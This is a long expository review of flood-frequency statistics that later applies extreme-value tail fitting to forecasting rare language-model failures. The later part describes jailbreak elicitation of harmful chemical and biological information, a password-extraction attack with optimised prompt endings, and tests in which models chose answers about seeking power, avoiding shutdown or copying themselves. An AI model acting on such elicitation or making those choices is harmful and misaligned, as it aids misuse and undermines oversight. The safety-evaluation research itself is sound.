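Roop-Eckart and colleagues present the study as a teaching example and call its results "not appropriate for actual risk assessments". They considered only overtopping and used only three hydrographs, which they treated as equally likely. Their comparison is good evidence that whether a dam is judged safe can depend on which curve an engineer picks, even when the curves agree at the 100-year flood. It gives little reason to think Pueblo Dam itself is unsafe, because that conclusion would require trusting the mixed GEV at 25,000 years and beyond.

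### Modelling the storms instead

Engineers can also estimate rare floods by simulating the rainfall that causes them and the runoff that follows. The Bureau recommends these physical models for the most extreme floods because it is so uncertain how far a fitted curve can be extended. England, Julien and Velleux (2014) applied this approach to the river above Pueblo in *Physically-based extreme flood frequency with stochastic storm transposition and paleoflood data*.

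They began with the 15 most extreme storms recorded from 1894 to 1997 in a region of about a million square kilometres east of the Continental Divide, most of which had never reached the Arkansas basin. They simulated each storm at 1,000 random positions over or near the basin and calculated the basin's average rainfall each time. They then combined these results with how often such storms occur in the region and how likely one is to land close enough to drop rain on the basin. A storm the size of the one in June 1921, for example, reaches the basin only if its centre falls within about 3.5% of the region. *Six Decades of Rainfall and Flood Frequency Analysis Using Stochastic Storm Transposition*, by Wright, Yu and England, describes the method as a probabilistic alternative to the probable maximum precipitation, the rainfall estimate behind the probable maximum flood.

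England and colleagues converted rainfall into floods with a model that divides the basin into nearly 13,000 grid cells and calculates how much rain soaks into the ground and how the rest flows over the land and down the river channels. When storms could cover the whole basin, the model estimated a 100-year flood at Pueblo of 2,550 m³/s and a 10,000-year flood of 8,000 m³/s. These estimates looked too high because the flood curve was well above both the 1921 flood and the terrace limit.

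They then confined the storm centres to the lower, eastern part of the basin and limited the area a storm could cover, because radar and storm records showed that extreme rain rarely reaches the mountains. This lowered the flood curve at Pueblo enough to agree with the terrace evidence. Upstream at Parkdale, the simulated floods still exceeded the limit inferred from a similar terrace, so the model may still have overestimated the flood risk.

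The simulated flood curve flattens at high return periods, whereas log-Pearson III keeps rising steeply and the mixed GEV rises faster still. If the flattening is real, the dam is safer than either fitted curve suggests. But the flattening is partly a result of the method, which moves the 15 recorded storms around without making any of them wetter. The worst storm in the catalogue therefore limits the simulated rainfall. A century of storms from a large region provides much more evidence than one river's record, but it may not include the worst storm possible.

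Starting the simulations with nearly saturated soil instead of dry soil made the largest floods about 1.6 times as big and the more frequent ones about 2.5 times as big. England and colleagues gave every simulated flood the same storm pattern, taken from a 1964 storm in Montana. They did not calculate how uncertain the results were.

Roop-Eckart and colleagues report that the 2014 study found the dam adequate under the Bureau's standard, but the 2014 paper gives flood peaks and hydrographs and leaves the dam's risk analysis for later. Its rainfall estimates extend to a yearly chance of about 1 in 50,000, so even this method would need extrapolation to reach a return period of 131,000 years. But it avoids inferring the rainstorm floods from a record made up mostly of snowmelt peaks.

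Because the available methods give such different answers, Roop-Eckart and colleagues suggest that it may be better to reduce the number of people a failure would kill, through early warnings, evacuation plans and keeping new housing out of the flood zone. The Bureau's standard limits expected deaths, so the required return period falls in proportion to the death toll. If these measures reduced the toll to 25, the dam would meet the standard even at the mixed GEV's lowest estimate of 25,000 years.

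## Eastern Australia: identifying two components in short records

The best-fitting model at Pueblo had seven parameters, but the record contained only about ten large floods from which to estimate its upper component. A common objection to mixture models is that a gauge record may hold too little information to estimate them. Totaro and colleagues tested the four-parameter TCEV on 31 rivers in New South Wales and Queensland, each with 70 to 101 years of annual peaks. They compared it with the method in Australia's national flood guide, which fits a single log-Pearson III curve and disregards the exact sizes of unusually small floods. The two methods fitted about equally well at most sites, and the TCEV gave much narrower uncertainty intervals for rare floods, although it has one more parameter.

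### Censoring the small floods

The case for disregarding small floods goes back to *Dilettantism in hydrology* (Klemeš, 1986). Klemeš saw no hydrological reason why the largest floods should depend on flows in years without floods, or why the chance of a severe storm should depend on snowfall in the driest winters. In an ordinary fit, however, estimates of the largest floods do depend on the small flows, because a year in which the river hardly rose counts as much as a year with a large flood.

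Censoring limits this influence, as on Orestimba Creek in California. The Australian guide uses the same statistical test as Bulletin 17C to find unusually low peaks. If the test flags m peaks below a threshold c, the likelihood of the record becomes

F(c)^m × f(q₁) × f(q₂) × …,

where F is the fitted chance of staying below a flow, f is the corresponding density and the q's are the remaining peaks. The small floods still help to determine how much probability lies below c, but their sizes have no effect on the curve above it.

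Censoring the flagged peaks can remove a large part of the record. In the Australian study, the test flagged peaks at 24 of the 31 sites, and at nine of them it flagged at least 40% of the years. On the Nowendoc River, censoring left 39 of the 76 peaks to estimate three parameters from.

A mixture model can address the same problem by fitting a separate component to the small floods. The analyst keeps every peak but needs enough of them to distinguish the components.

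### How a component disappears from the data

When the record holds too little information to identify one of the components, the fit is degenerate. With the TCEV, this can happen in two ways:

- In component degeneracy, one component contributes almost nothing at any flow in the record, because its yearly rate λ or its mean flood size θ is close to zero.
- In Gumbel degeneracy, the two components have the same λ and θ, so the TCEV is just a single Gumbel distribution.

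A longer record can resolve component degeneracy if the missing type of flood occurs occasionally, but it can't resolve Gumbel degeneracy, because in that case the floods come from only one population.

Maximum likelihood gives one best set of parameters, which can hide very different sets that fit almost as well. Totaro and colleagues instead used a Bayesian method. They started with a weak prior, a broad range of values they considered possible before seeing the data, and drew at least 60,000 combinations of the four parameters. Combinations that explained the peaks better came up more often. As in the 1986 comment on the TCEV, component 2 was the one with the larger θ, which controls the far tail.

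If the data identify a component, the drawn values of its λ and θ cluster around one point. If they don't, the values scatter over a wide region in which the component has no visible effect on the annual peaks.

Totaro and colleagues also calculated two diagnostics from each draw. The first is the share of floods above a flow q that belong to component 2:

Ψ₂(q) = λ₂e^(−q/θ₂) / (λ₁e^(−q/θ₁) + λ₂e^(−q/θ₂)).

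If the record contains both components, this share should rise from near 0 at low flows to near 1 at high flows, as the rare type's share did on the invented river in the earlier TCEV example.

The second diagnostic, P₂, is the chance that component 2 produces the largest flood of the year. It does not depend on any particular flow. Multiplying P₂ by the length of the record in years gives the expected number of annual peaks from component 2. On the invented river, P₂ is about 10%.

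As a check, Totaro and colleagues drew 100 artificial peaks from a single Gumbel distribution. The method recovered the true λ and θ as the parameters of component 2, with P₂ close to 1. The values for component 1 were scattered widely, as expected, because the data came from only one distribution.

### The Barron River at 100 and 25 years

The next test used artificial data known to contain two components. Totaro and colleagues fitted the TCEV to data from the Barron River at Picnic Crossing, in northern Queensland, and generated a 100-year record from the fitted parameters. They then applied their method to the whole record and to its first 25 years.

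Records of 100 years were long enough to identify all four parameters. Component 2 dominated for floods larger than about the 2-year flood, and the average estimate of P₂ was 63%. But individual estimates ranged from 30% to 90%, so even 100 years of peaks gave only a rough estimate of each component's share of the annual maxima.

A 25-year record could be expected to contain about 17 peaks from component 2 and eight from component 1. The estimates for component 2 were still well identified and agreed with those from the full record. For component 1, the drawn values of θ₁ formed two separate clusters, and only one was near the 100-year estimate. The short record also made component 2 seem dominant at all but the lowest flows, which the river exceeds in more than nine years out of ten.

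The short record therefore lost the component that mattered less for rare floods. If component 1 had produced the 17 peaks and component 2 the eight, the record would have lost component 2, which mattered more for them.

### How the two methods compared on 31 rivers

At Pueblo, Roop-Eckart and colleagues could rank their models by AIC because they had fitted all of them to the same data. Totaro and colleagues could not do this in Australia, because censoring left log-Pearson III fitted to only part of many records. Instead, they plotted the annual peaks against each curve and counted how many lay outside its 95% limits. They also divided the width of the 95% interval for a rare flood by the flood's estimated size.

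| | Log-Pearson III with censoring | TCEV |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with any peak outside the limits | 6 | 16 |
| Sites with four or more outside | 0 | 5 |
| Most peaks outside at one site | 3 | 7 |
| Peaks outside, all sites (of 2,456) | 9 | 42 |
| Relative width of the 50-year and 100-year intervals | about 2 | 1 |

Five sites account for 28 of the TCEV's 42 misses. On the Boorowa River, for example, six of 83 peaks lay outside the limits. Three were only just outside, but the other three, the largest floods on record, were well above the upper limit. The fit included these floods, but the TCEV's tail was still too low for them. None of the peaks lay outside the log-Pearson III limits, although the method had censored 29% of them.

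Censoring low peaks may help log-Pearson III follow the largest floods, but Totaro and colleagues think its better count is more likely due to its wider limits. The Williams River record supports this explanation. The test flagged no low peaks there, so both methods used all 88 peaks, yet four lay outside the TCEV's limits and none lay outside the log-Pearson III limits.

Wider limits contain more points even if the curve fits no better. On Swan Creek, all 101 peaks were within both sets of limits, even though log-Pearson III overestimated the four largest floods and the TCEV underestimated the second to fourth largest.

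The 31 records are also not 31 independent tests, because the sites lie in four clusters and some are on the same river.

The diagnostics show why the TCEV worked adequately on records of this length. The average P₂ was above one half at 27 of the 31 sites. Component 2 accounted for more than 90% of exceedances of the 5-year flood at all but two sites. The parameters of component 2 were well identified everywhere, while component 1 was well identified on some rivers and degenerate on others.

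Totaro and colleagues divided the records of three rivers into halves and then quarters, the shortest about 20 years long. Component 2 was still well identified in these short records, but component 1 often was not. In one quarter of the Boorowa record, however, component 1 produced most of the annual peaks, so the floods that appear common in a short record can differ from those that are common in the full record.

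On most of these rivers, component 1 fitted the smallest annual peaks, so they had little effect on the tail, much as if they had been censored. Totaro and colleagues suggest that the small peaks and the rarer floods may come from different processes, in a region where the climate varies over decades, but they treat this as a hypothesis to test with other data. Bardsley's warning about the Orari River applies here too, because a component that improves the fit to the smallest peaks is weak evidence of a second kind of flood.

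### Why narrow intervals don't show accuracy

The TCEV's intervals were narrow partly because most of the annual peaks came from component 2 and helped to estimate its tail, and partly because the model assumes the tail is exponential. Once component 2 dominates, the TCEV is a two-parameter Gumbel curve, with its shape parameter fixed at zero. Log-Pearson III requires an estimate of skew, and a small change in skew can greatly change the estimated 100-year flood.

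Suppose we fit two curves to the same annual peaks from a Gumbel distribution. One is a Gumbel curve, whose shape is fixed, and the other is a generalized extreme value curve, whose shape parameter must be estimated. By standard large-sample formulas, the second curve's 95% interval is about 1.8 times as wide for the 100-year flood and 2.7 times as wide for the 1,000-year flood. Most of the twofold difference in Australia could therefore come from the assumption about the tail.

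The narrower interval is an improvement if the assumption is right, but if the tail is heavier, the interval will be too narrow and centered too low. Suppose the peaks follow a generalized extreme value distribution with a shape parameter of 0.2 and scale σ. A Gumbel distribution fitted to 80 of them by L-moments would put the 100-year flood about 1.7σ too low on average. Its calculated 95% interval would extend only about 1.2σ on either side of the estimate, so it would usually exclude the true value.

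Macdonald, Merz and colleagues (2025) note in *Heavy-tailed flood peak distributions* that observed flood peaks often have heavier tails than an exponential, and that assuming a light tail can lead to underestimates of extreme floods. The TCEV can resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over a limited range, as it moves from one component to the other, but above that range it rises like a Gumbel curve again. Too light a tail would produce misses like those for the three largest floods on the Boorowa River, although three misses could also be chance.

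Totaro and colleagues leave open which method's intervals better reflect the true uncertainty. They know of no physical justification for log-Pearson III and describe its skew as a device for bending the curve. The TCEV's assumptions do have a physical meaning, and hydrologists can test them with data other than annual peaks. With a continuous flow record, they could check whether the sizes of all large floods follow an exponential distribution and whether the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution.

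### When the rare component controls the tail

In eastern Australia, the common component controlled the tail, whereas on the Italian rivers the rare one did. Rossi and colleagues warned in 1984 that the rare component's parameters were especially uncertain. Totaro and colleagues say the TCEV still needs to be compared with log-Pearson III in regions where the rare component controls the tail.

The invented river shows how much the precision of a 100-year flood estimate depends on the number of rare floods in the record. Its rare floods have a mean size of 400 m³/s, and its true 100-year flood is 1,199 m³/s. With five rare floods in the record, the estimated mean would have a standard error of about 45%, even if the analyst knew which floods they were. If everything else were known exactly, underestimating the mean by one standard error would give a 100-year flood of about 780 m³/s, and overestimating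 it by one standard error would give about 1,730 m³/s. With 60 rare floods, roughly the number of component-2 peaks to expect in a century on the Barron River, errors of one standard error would give a range of 1,050 to 1,350 m³/s.

A short record might also contain no annual peaks of the rare type. On the invented river, the chance of this is about 8% for a 25-year record. The peaks would then look like a sample from a single Gumbel distribution, the case that Totaro and colleagues checked with artificial data. The fit would probably assign the common floods to component 2 and give a P₂ close to 1. The diagnostics would correctly show that the data support only one component, but they would not show whether the river has only one type of flood or a second type that has not yet appeared.

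Klemeš, in *The Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts*, gives the example of eastern Canada, where snowmelt causes most annual peaks but an occasional hurricane causes a flood far larger than snowmelt could produce. If no hurricane came while the river was being measured, neither censoring nor fitting a second component can recover the size of a hurricane flood from the gauge record.

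The weak prior in the Australian study also excludes very rare types of flood. Its lowest possible yearly rate is e⁻⁵, or about one flood in 148 years. Totaro and colleagues chose this limit to keep the sampler away from values they considered irrelevant in practice. The limit did no harm on rivers where the tail component was common, but an engineer assessing a dam may care about a type of storm that reaches the valley once in 300 years. That engineer would need a different prior, and information from historical floods, terrace deposits or storms elsewhere in the region.

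### Bias, variance and the number of floods

Choosing between one curve and several means weighing bias, the average error, against variance, which measures how much the estimates differ between records. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance.

Suppose that, with a short record, a single curve's estimates are 20% too low on average with a standard deviation of 15%, while separate curves have no bias but a standard deviation of 30%. The single curve is then more accurate, with a root-mean-square error of 25% compared with 30% for the separate curves. A record four times as long would halve both standard deviations but leave the bias unchanged. The error would then be 21% for the single curve and 15% for the separate curves, so the separate curves would be more accurate.

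Fischer (2021), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and flood-type-differentiated mixture models*, estimated both errors on artificial records with five flood types, using 1,000 records for each setting. One method fitted a generalized extreme value curve to the annual maxima. The other fitted a generalized Pareto curve to all floods of each type above a threshold and then combined the types with a product. The table gives results for the 100-year flood from 100 years of data, as fractions of the true flood.

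| Five flood types | Annual maxima: bias | Annual maxima: spread | Separate curves: bias | Separate curves: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike, one flood of each a year | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| All alike, two floods of each a year | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Two with heavier tails, one flood of each a year | 0.12 | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Two with heavier tails, two floods of each a year | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

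Fischer labels the spread as root mean squared error, but several of these values are smaller than the average bias, which is impossible for a root mean squared error. The values probably show the variation between records.

Fischer recommends separate curves where a river has many floods a year or where one or two flood types differ strongly from the others. Annual maxima are adequate where the types are similar and each produces about one flood a year. Fischer defines bias as positive when the method underestimates the flood.

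The bias figures for annual maxima are hard to accept as evidence for this advice. In the first two rows, all five types are identical, so there is no mixture and a single generalized extreme value curve should fit the annual maxima well. Yet the reported bias is as large as 41%.

The design of the simulation seems to be the cause. Fischer's formula for the true distribution implies about four floods a year above the threshold in both rows, but the artificial annual peaks are the largest of five floods in the first row and of ten in the second. The published procedure also appears to add the threshold to each peak twice. With these settings, the 100-year flood for the artificial peaks, calculated directly without fitting a curve, is 20% too high in the first row and 39% too high in the second, very close to the reported biases of 21% and 41%. If this explanation is right, most of the bias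 comes from the simulation, and annual maxima led to overestimates instead of underestimates.

Judged by spread, the case for separate curves is stronger on rivers with many floods. When each type produced two floods a year instead of one, the spread for separate curves fell from 0.137 to 0.098, almost exactly the reduction expected from doubling a sample. The annual-maximum method gained nothing from the extra floods because it still used only one peak a year. In the second row, the separate curves used 1,000 floods and the annual maxima only 100.

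Much of this gain may come from using more floods rather than sorting them by type. The comparison also favoured separate curves because Fischer generated the data from that model and supplied the true chance that each type stays below its threshold.

Fischer's two conditions can also conflict. On the Lehigh River, cyclone floods differ strongly from other floods, which favours separate curves, but most of the gauges had recorded fewer than ten cyclone floods. When the analyst uses only annual maxima, as in the TCEV fits, adding a component doesn't provide any more floods to fit.

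## Forecasting rare language-model failures from one fitted tail

AI developers also need to estimate events rarer than any in their data. They test a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before release, but users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast the worst failures of a large deployment from a small test. The researchers score and rank the test prompts by how close each one comes to causing a failure, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. This is a single-distribution fit, because one line has to describe every kind of prompt.

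*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) illustrates the problem using a failure that one prompt in a hundred million is likely to cause. A test of a million prompts would have about a 99% chance of including none of these prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. *Forecasting rare behaviors*, Anthropic's general-audience summary of the 2025 paper, makes the same point about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A jailbreak technique might fail thousands of times in testing and still work after a million attempts.

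### From answers to elicitation scores

A tester who records only whether each answer was harmful cannot tell a nearly dangerous prompt from a safe one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal 9,999 times and harmful instructions once. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can sample many answers and count how many show it. For one exact wording, the tester can also calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

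The elicitation probability plays the part of a flood's size. It can range over many orders of magnitude but can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues convert it to an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p),

where p is the elicitation probability and the logarithms are natural. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in a hundred gives −1.53 and one in two gives 0.37. The score has no upper limit as p approaches 1. Hydrologists use the same formula for the horizontal axis of a Gumbel plot, but they apply it to the chance of staying below a flow, whereas here it rescales the measured quantity itself.

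### Fitting and extending the line

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, which is the counterpart of the n-year flood. To forecast it, the Gumbel-tail method uses the survival function S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ, and assumes that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative slope a. The method has four steps:

1. Score the m test prompts and rank them.
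2. Give the i-th highest score a survival of i/(m + 1). (The 2025 paper does not state this formula, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that it matches the points in one of its figures. It is also the simple ranking formula for annual flood peaks.)
3. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares.
4. Set S to 1/n, which gives a score of −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

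A straight line here means an exponential tail, which has a shape parameter of zero. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below. A test of 1,000 prompts covers only the first two rows, and the other rows are extrapolated from the line.

| One prompt in | has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
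| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

None of the 1,000 test prompts would be likely to produce a harmful answer even if the tester sampled it hundreds of times, but the worst of ten million prompts would produce one about every 15 attempts.

Ten scores are few for such a long extension. Even a statistically efficient estimate of an exponential tail's scale from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of its value. With everything else in the example known exactly, an error of that size in either direction would change the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 from 1 in 460 to about 1 in 3,100 or 1 in 110.

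Extreme value theory allows bounded, exponential and heavy tails. Jones and colleagues expect an exponential tail partly by analogy with training. Language models' prediction error falls roughly as a power law with more training, and taking the highest score from a larger set of prompts resembles further optimisation. This analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but the fit still has to be checked against the data.

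Ten scores are too few to test this reliably. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape parameter as one divided by the square root of the number of scores when the tail is exponential. With ten scores the error is about 0.32, so a tail with a shape of 0.2 or −0.2 would be hard to tell from an exponential tail, whose shape is 0. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 400 scores from the tail. The paper checks such estimates against criteria fixed in advance, including how well the curve fits and whether the shape stays stable when the threshold changes.

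### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted tail to forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment prompts. The forecast is Q(n).
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. If Q(n′) equals the threshold, the forecast is 1/n′. In the invented example, about one prompt in 510,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%.
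- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n prompts gets one answer. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random, using the test data for the common range and the fitted line for the tail.

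*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with a related problem, in which the prompts stay fixed and the number of attempts at each grows. The chance of at least one success on a given prompt grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of at least one 100-year flood grows with the number of years.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key term of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. They then measured how likely four models were to produce a particular harmful sentence: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku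 and the base model of each, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

They randomly split each set of queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then forecast each deployment set's worst-query risk and checked the forecast against the measured value. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores in the test set, a method they call log-normal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The last two rows come from separate tests on misaligned actions.

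| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For worst-query risk in the misuse tests, the Gumbel-tail method's average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts 72%. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

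The forecast errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors would matter little in practice, because the probabilities were tiny. The average error in the probability was below 0.02 for both methods.

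There were also few tests of forecasts for the largest deployments. Each substance had 100,000 queries, enough for only one deployment set of 90,000, so each size of test set gave at most 76 forecasts (19 substances times four models).

The log-normal method did worst on behaviour frequency. Its error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test sets grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the Gumbel-tail method's error fell slightly. Larger test sets left only rarer behaviours to forecast, and the extra data could not correct a curve of the wrong shape. The log-normal curve is fitted to every score, so harmless queries affect its tail, just as small floods can distort an ordinary flood fit. The Gumbel-tail method avoids this by using only the ten highest scores.

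A specific sentence is only a rough stand-in for harmful help, since a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained the key term. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the method's forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test gave an average error of 0.47. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method forecast a value above 50% three times out of four. Judging the method as an alarm would require its false-alarm rate as well as this hit rate.

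### What the tests covered about mixed prompts

Each misuse forecast concerned one substance and used queries generated from one prompt. The queries were split at random, so the test and deployment sets had the same underlying distribution. A comparable flood study would use only rivers with one known flood type. The good results therefore don't show how the method performs when one test includes prompts of very different risk.

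Some mixing could still have occurred, because the generating prompt asked for a specific scenario and an appropriate tone and style, and some kinds of query may have been much more effective than others. If one kind made up 1 in 10,000 queries, a test set of 1,000 would miss it about 90% of the time, while a deployment set of 90,000 would almost certainly contain it. Jones and colleagues did not break down their errors by kind of query, so we can't tell whether this caused any of the underestimates.

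The tests on misaligned actions come closer to a mixed population. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before users interact with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote nearly 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 domains such as sales and medicine, 15 tones, three levels of detail and three degrees of reliance on examples. The tested model, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance it chose the misaligned answer.

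No domain was rare in these tests, since a set of 1,000 system prompts would contain about 48 from each. But the design had 2,835 combinations of domain, tone, detail and examples, with 35 prompts for each. A test set of 1,000 would miss a given combination about 70% of the time, while a deployment set of 90,000 would contain about 32 examples of it. If a few combinations had been far riskier than the rest, the forecasts should have been worse, but they were quite accurate. Only 24% of the forecasts of worst-query risk for individual questions were too low.

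This is weak evidence that the method can handle mixing, because all the system prompts described ordinary assistants and may not have differed much in risk. The errors for worst-query risk were also small partly because a forecast can't be wrong by many orders of magnitude when a question has only two answers and the worst system prompt already makes the misaligned one fairly likely. On questions where no test prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the average error rose from 0.06 to 0.19.

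Jones and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They warn that forecasts from ten scores depend on which prompts happen to be in the test, and that a small test may not reach the extreme tail. They did not study how queries change between testing and deployment, although attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates and checking whether the test set captures the tail.

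### Why the fitted line misses

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method's worst-query forecasts directly and split their error into three parts.

One part comes from the ranking formula, i/(m + 1), which is right on average about each score's chance of being exceeded. But the fit uses the logarithm of that chance, and on that scale the highest scores are usually rarer than the formula implies. The extended line therefore tends to be too high even if the tail is perfectly exponential, and the bias grows the further the line is extended. In the invented example, the average forecast score for one prompt in 100,000 would correspond to a probability of about 1 in 70 instead of 1 in 460.

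This may explain why forecasts tended to be too high, increasingly so for longer extensions, when Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Other ranking formulas can remove the upward bias, but they would also lower the forecasts, so the share that were too low would probably rise above 34%.

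Another part comes from curvature. The line overshoots if the tail is lighter than exponential and falls short if it is heavier. Curvature can matter even when all prompts are of one type.

The remaining part, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the occupancy term, arises when deployment contains a rare, risky type of prompt that the test set lacks. If that type makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that m test prompts contain none of it and n deployment prompts contain at least one is

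(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

The line then describes only the common prompts, so the forecast is too low by the difference in score between the worst rare prompt and the worst common one. Fitting a more flexible curve to the same test scores would not help.

Schwarzer and Niekum created this case in an experiment. They told a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. Most of the prompts used ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% had endings that an algorithm had optimised against the model. Test sets of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while deployment sets of 891 usually contained at least one, and the forecasts were too low, as intended.

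They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, taken from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The unwanted behaviour was starting the reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The error did not steadily rise or fall with model size.

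This result is limited evidence against the method because the test had only 44 prompts. The ten highest scores make up nearly a quarter of them, so many of those scores may not belong to the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 prompts. In a separate analysis of toxic and flagged WildChat prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum measured a similar offensive-word score on Qwen3-0.6B, with deployment sets ten times the size of the test sets. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were too low on average, those from 5,000 were slightly too high and those from 25,000 were much too high. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores level off near a ceiling deep in the tail, but their checks did not confirm it. The tail of these scores clearly bends, but the experiments don't show that a rare type of prompt caused the bend.

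If scores on common prompts are little help in predicting scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common prompts can succeed. The proposed remedy is to train the model further, which can bring the rare scores closer to the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The training requires large sets of scored prompts that include the rare type, so it can't prepare a model for a type that nobody has collected.

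### Measuring rare failures without extending a line

Jones and colleagues tested models from 2024, now several generations old, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only fairly small models. Neither study shows how accurate the Gumbel-tail method is on current frontier models. In much of the other recent work, researchers try to measure rare failures more directly.

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* had already defined the general task as estimating the chance that a random input produces a given kind of output, when that chance is too small for ordinary sampling to detect. A common tool is importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures more frequent and then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to single prompts by creating unsafe versions of the tested model. With 500 samples,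 this approach can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would usually contain no failures. This approach could therefore supply better elicitation probabilities for the Gumbel-tail method.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* mixes the tested model with a second model that misbehaves more often, then extrapolates back to the tested model. A commenter on the post objected that the two models may misbehave in different ways. If the second model favours one insult and the tested model would use another, the extrapolation is based on the wrong insult and the estimate can be far too low. Overlooking a type of failure can therefore make the estimate wrong even for a single prompt.

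Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search across prompts instead. They keep the most severe cases from a first sample, generate similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeat. They multiply the chances of passing each stage to get the overall probability, so if one prompt in ten passes at each of three stages, the result is 1 in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations and included two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they tested only for excessively long answers. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution built with another language model, and changing that distribution changed the probabilities substantially. They warn against reading the results as real-world failure rates.

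OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation as part of the company's safety review. OpenAI replays the opening parts of real past conversations with a new model and counts the unwanted responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that outside researchers can do this without private logs, because public chat collections can also provide useful starting points. According to a forum post on the work, the simulation in a study of GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

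The simulation should reproduce the usual mix of prompts better than queries written for a test, but it can count only the failures that occur in it. A replay of 100,000 conversations would have about a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

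## What carries over from flood types to prompt types

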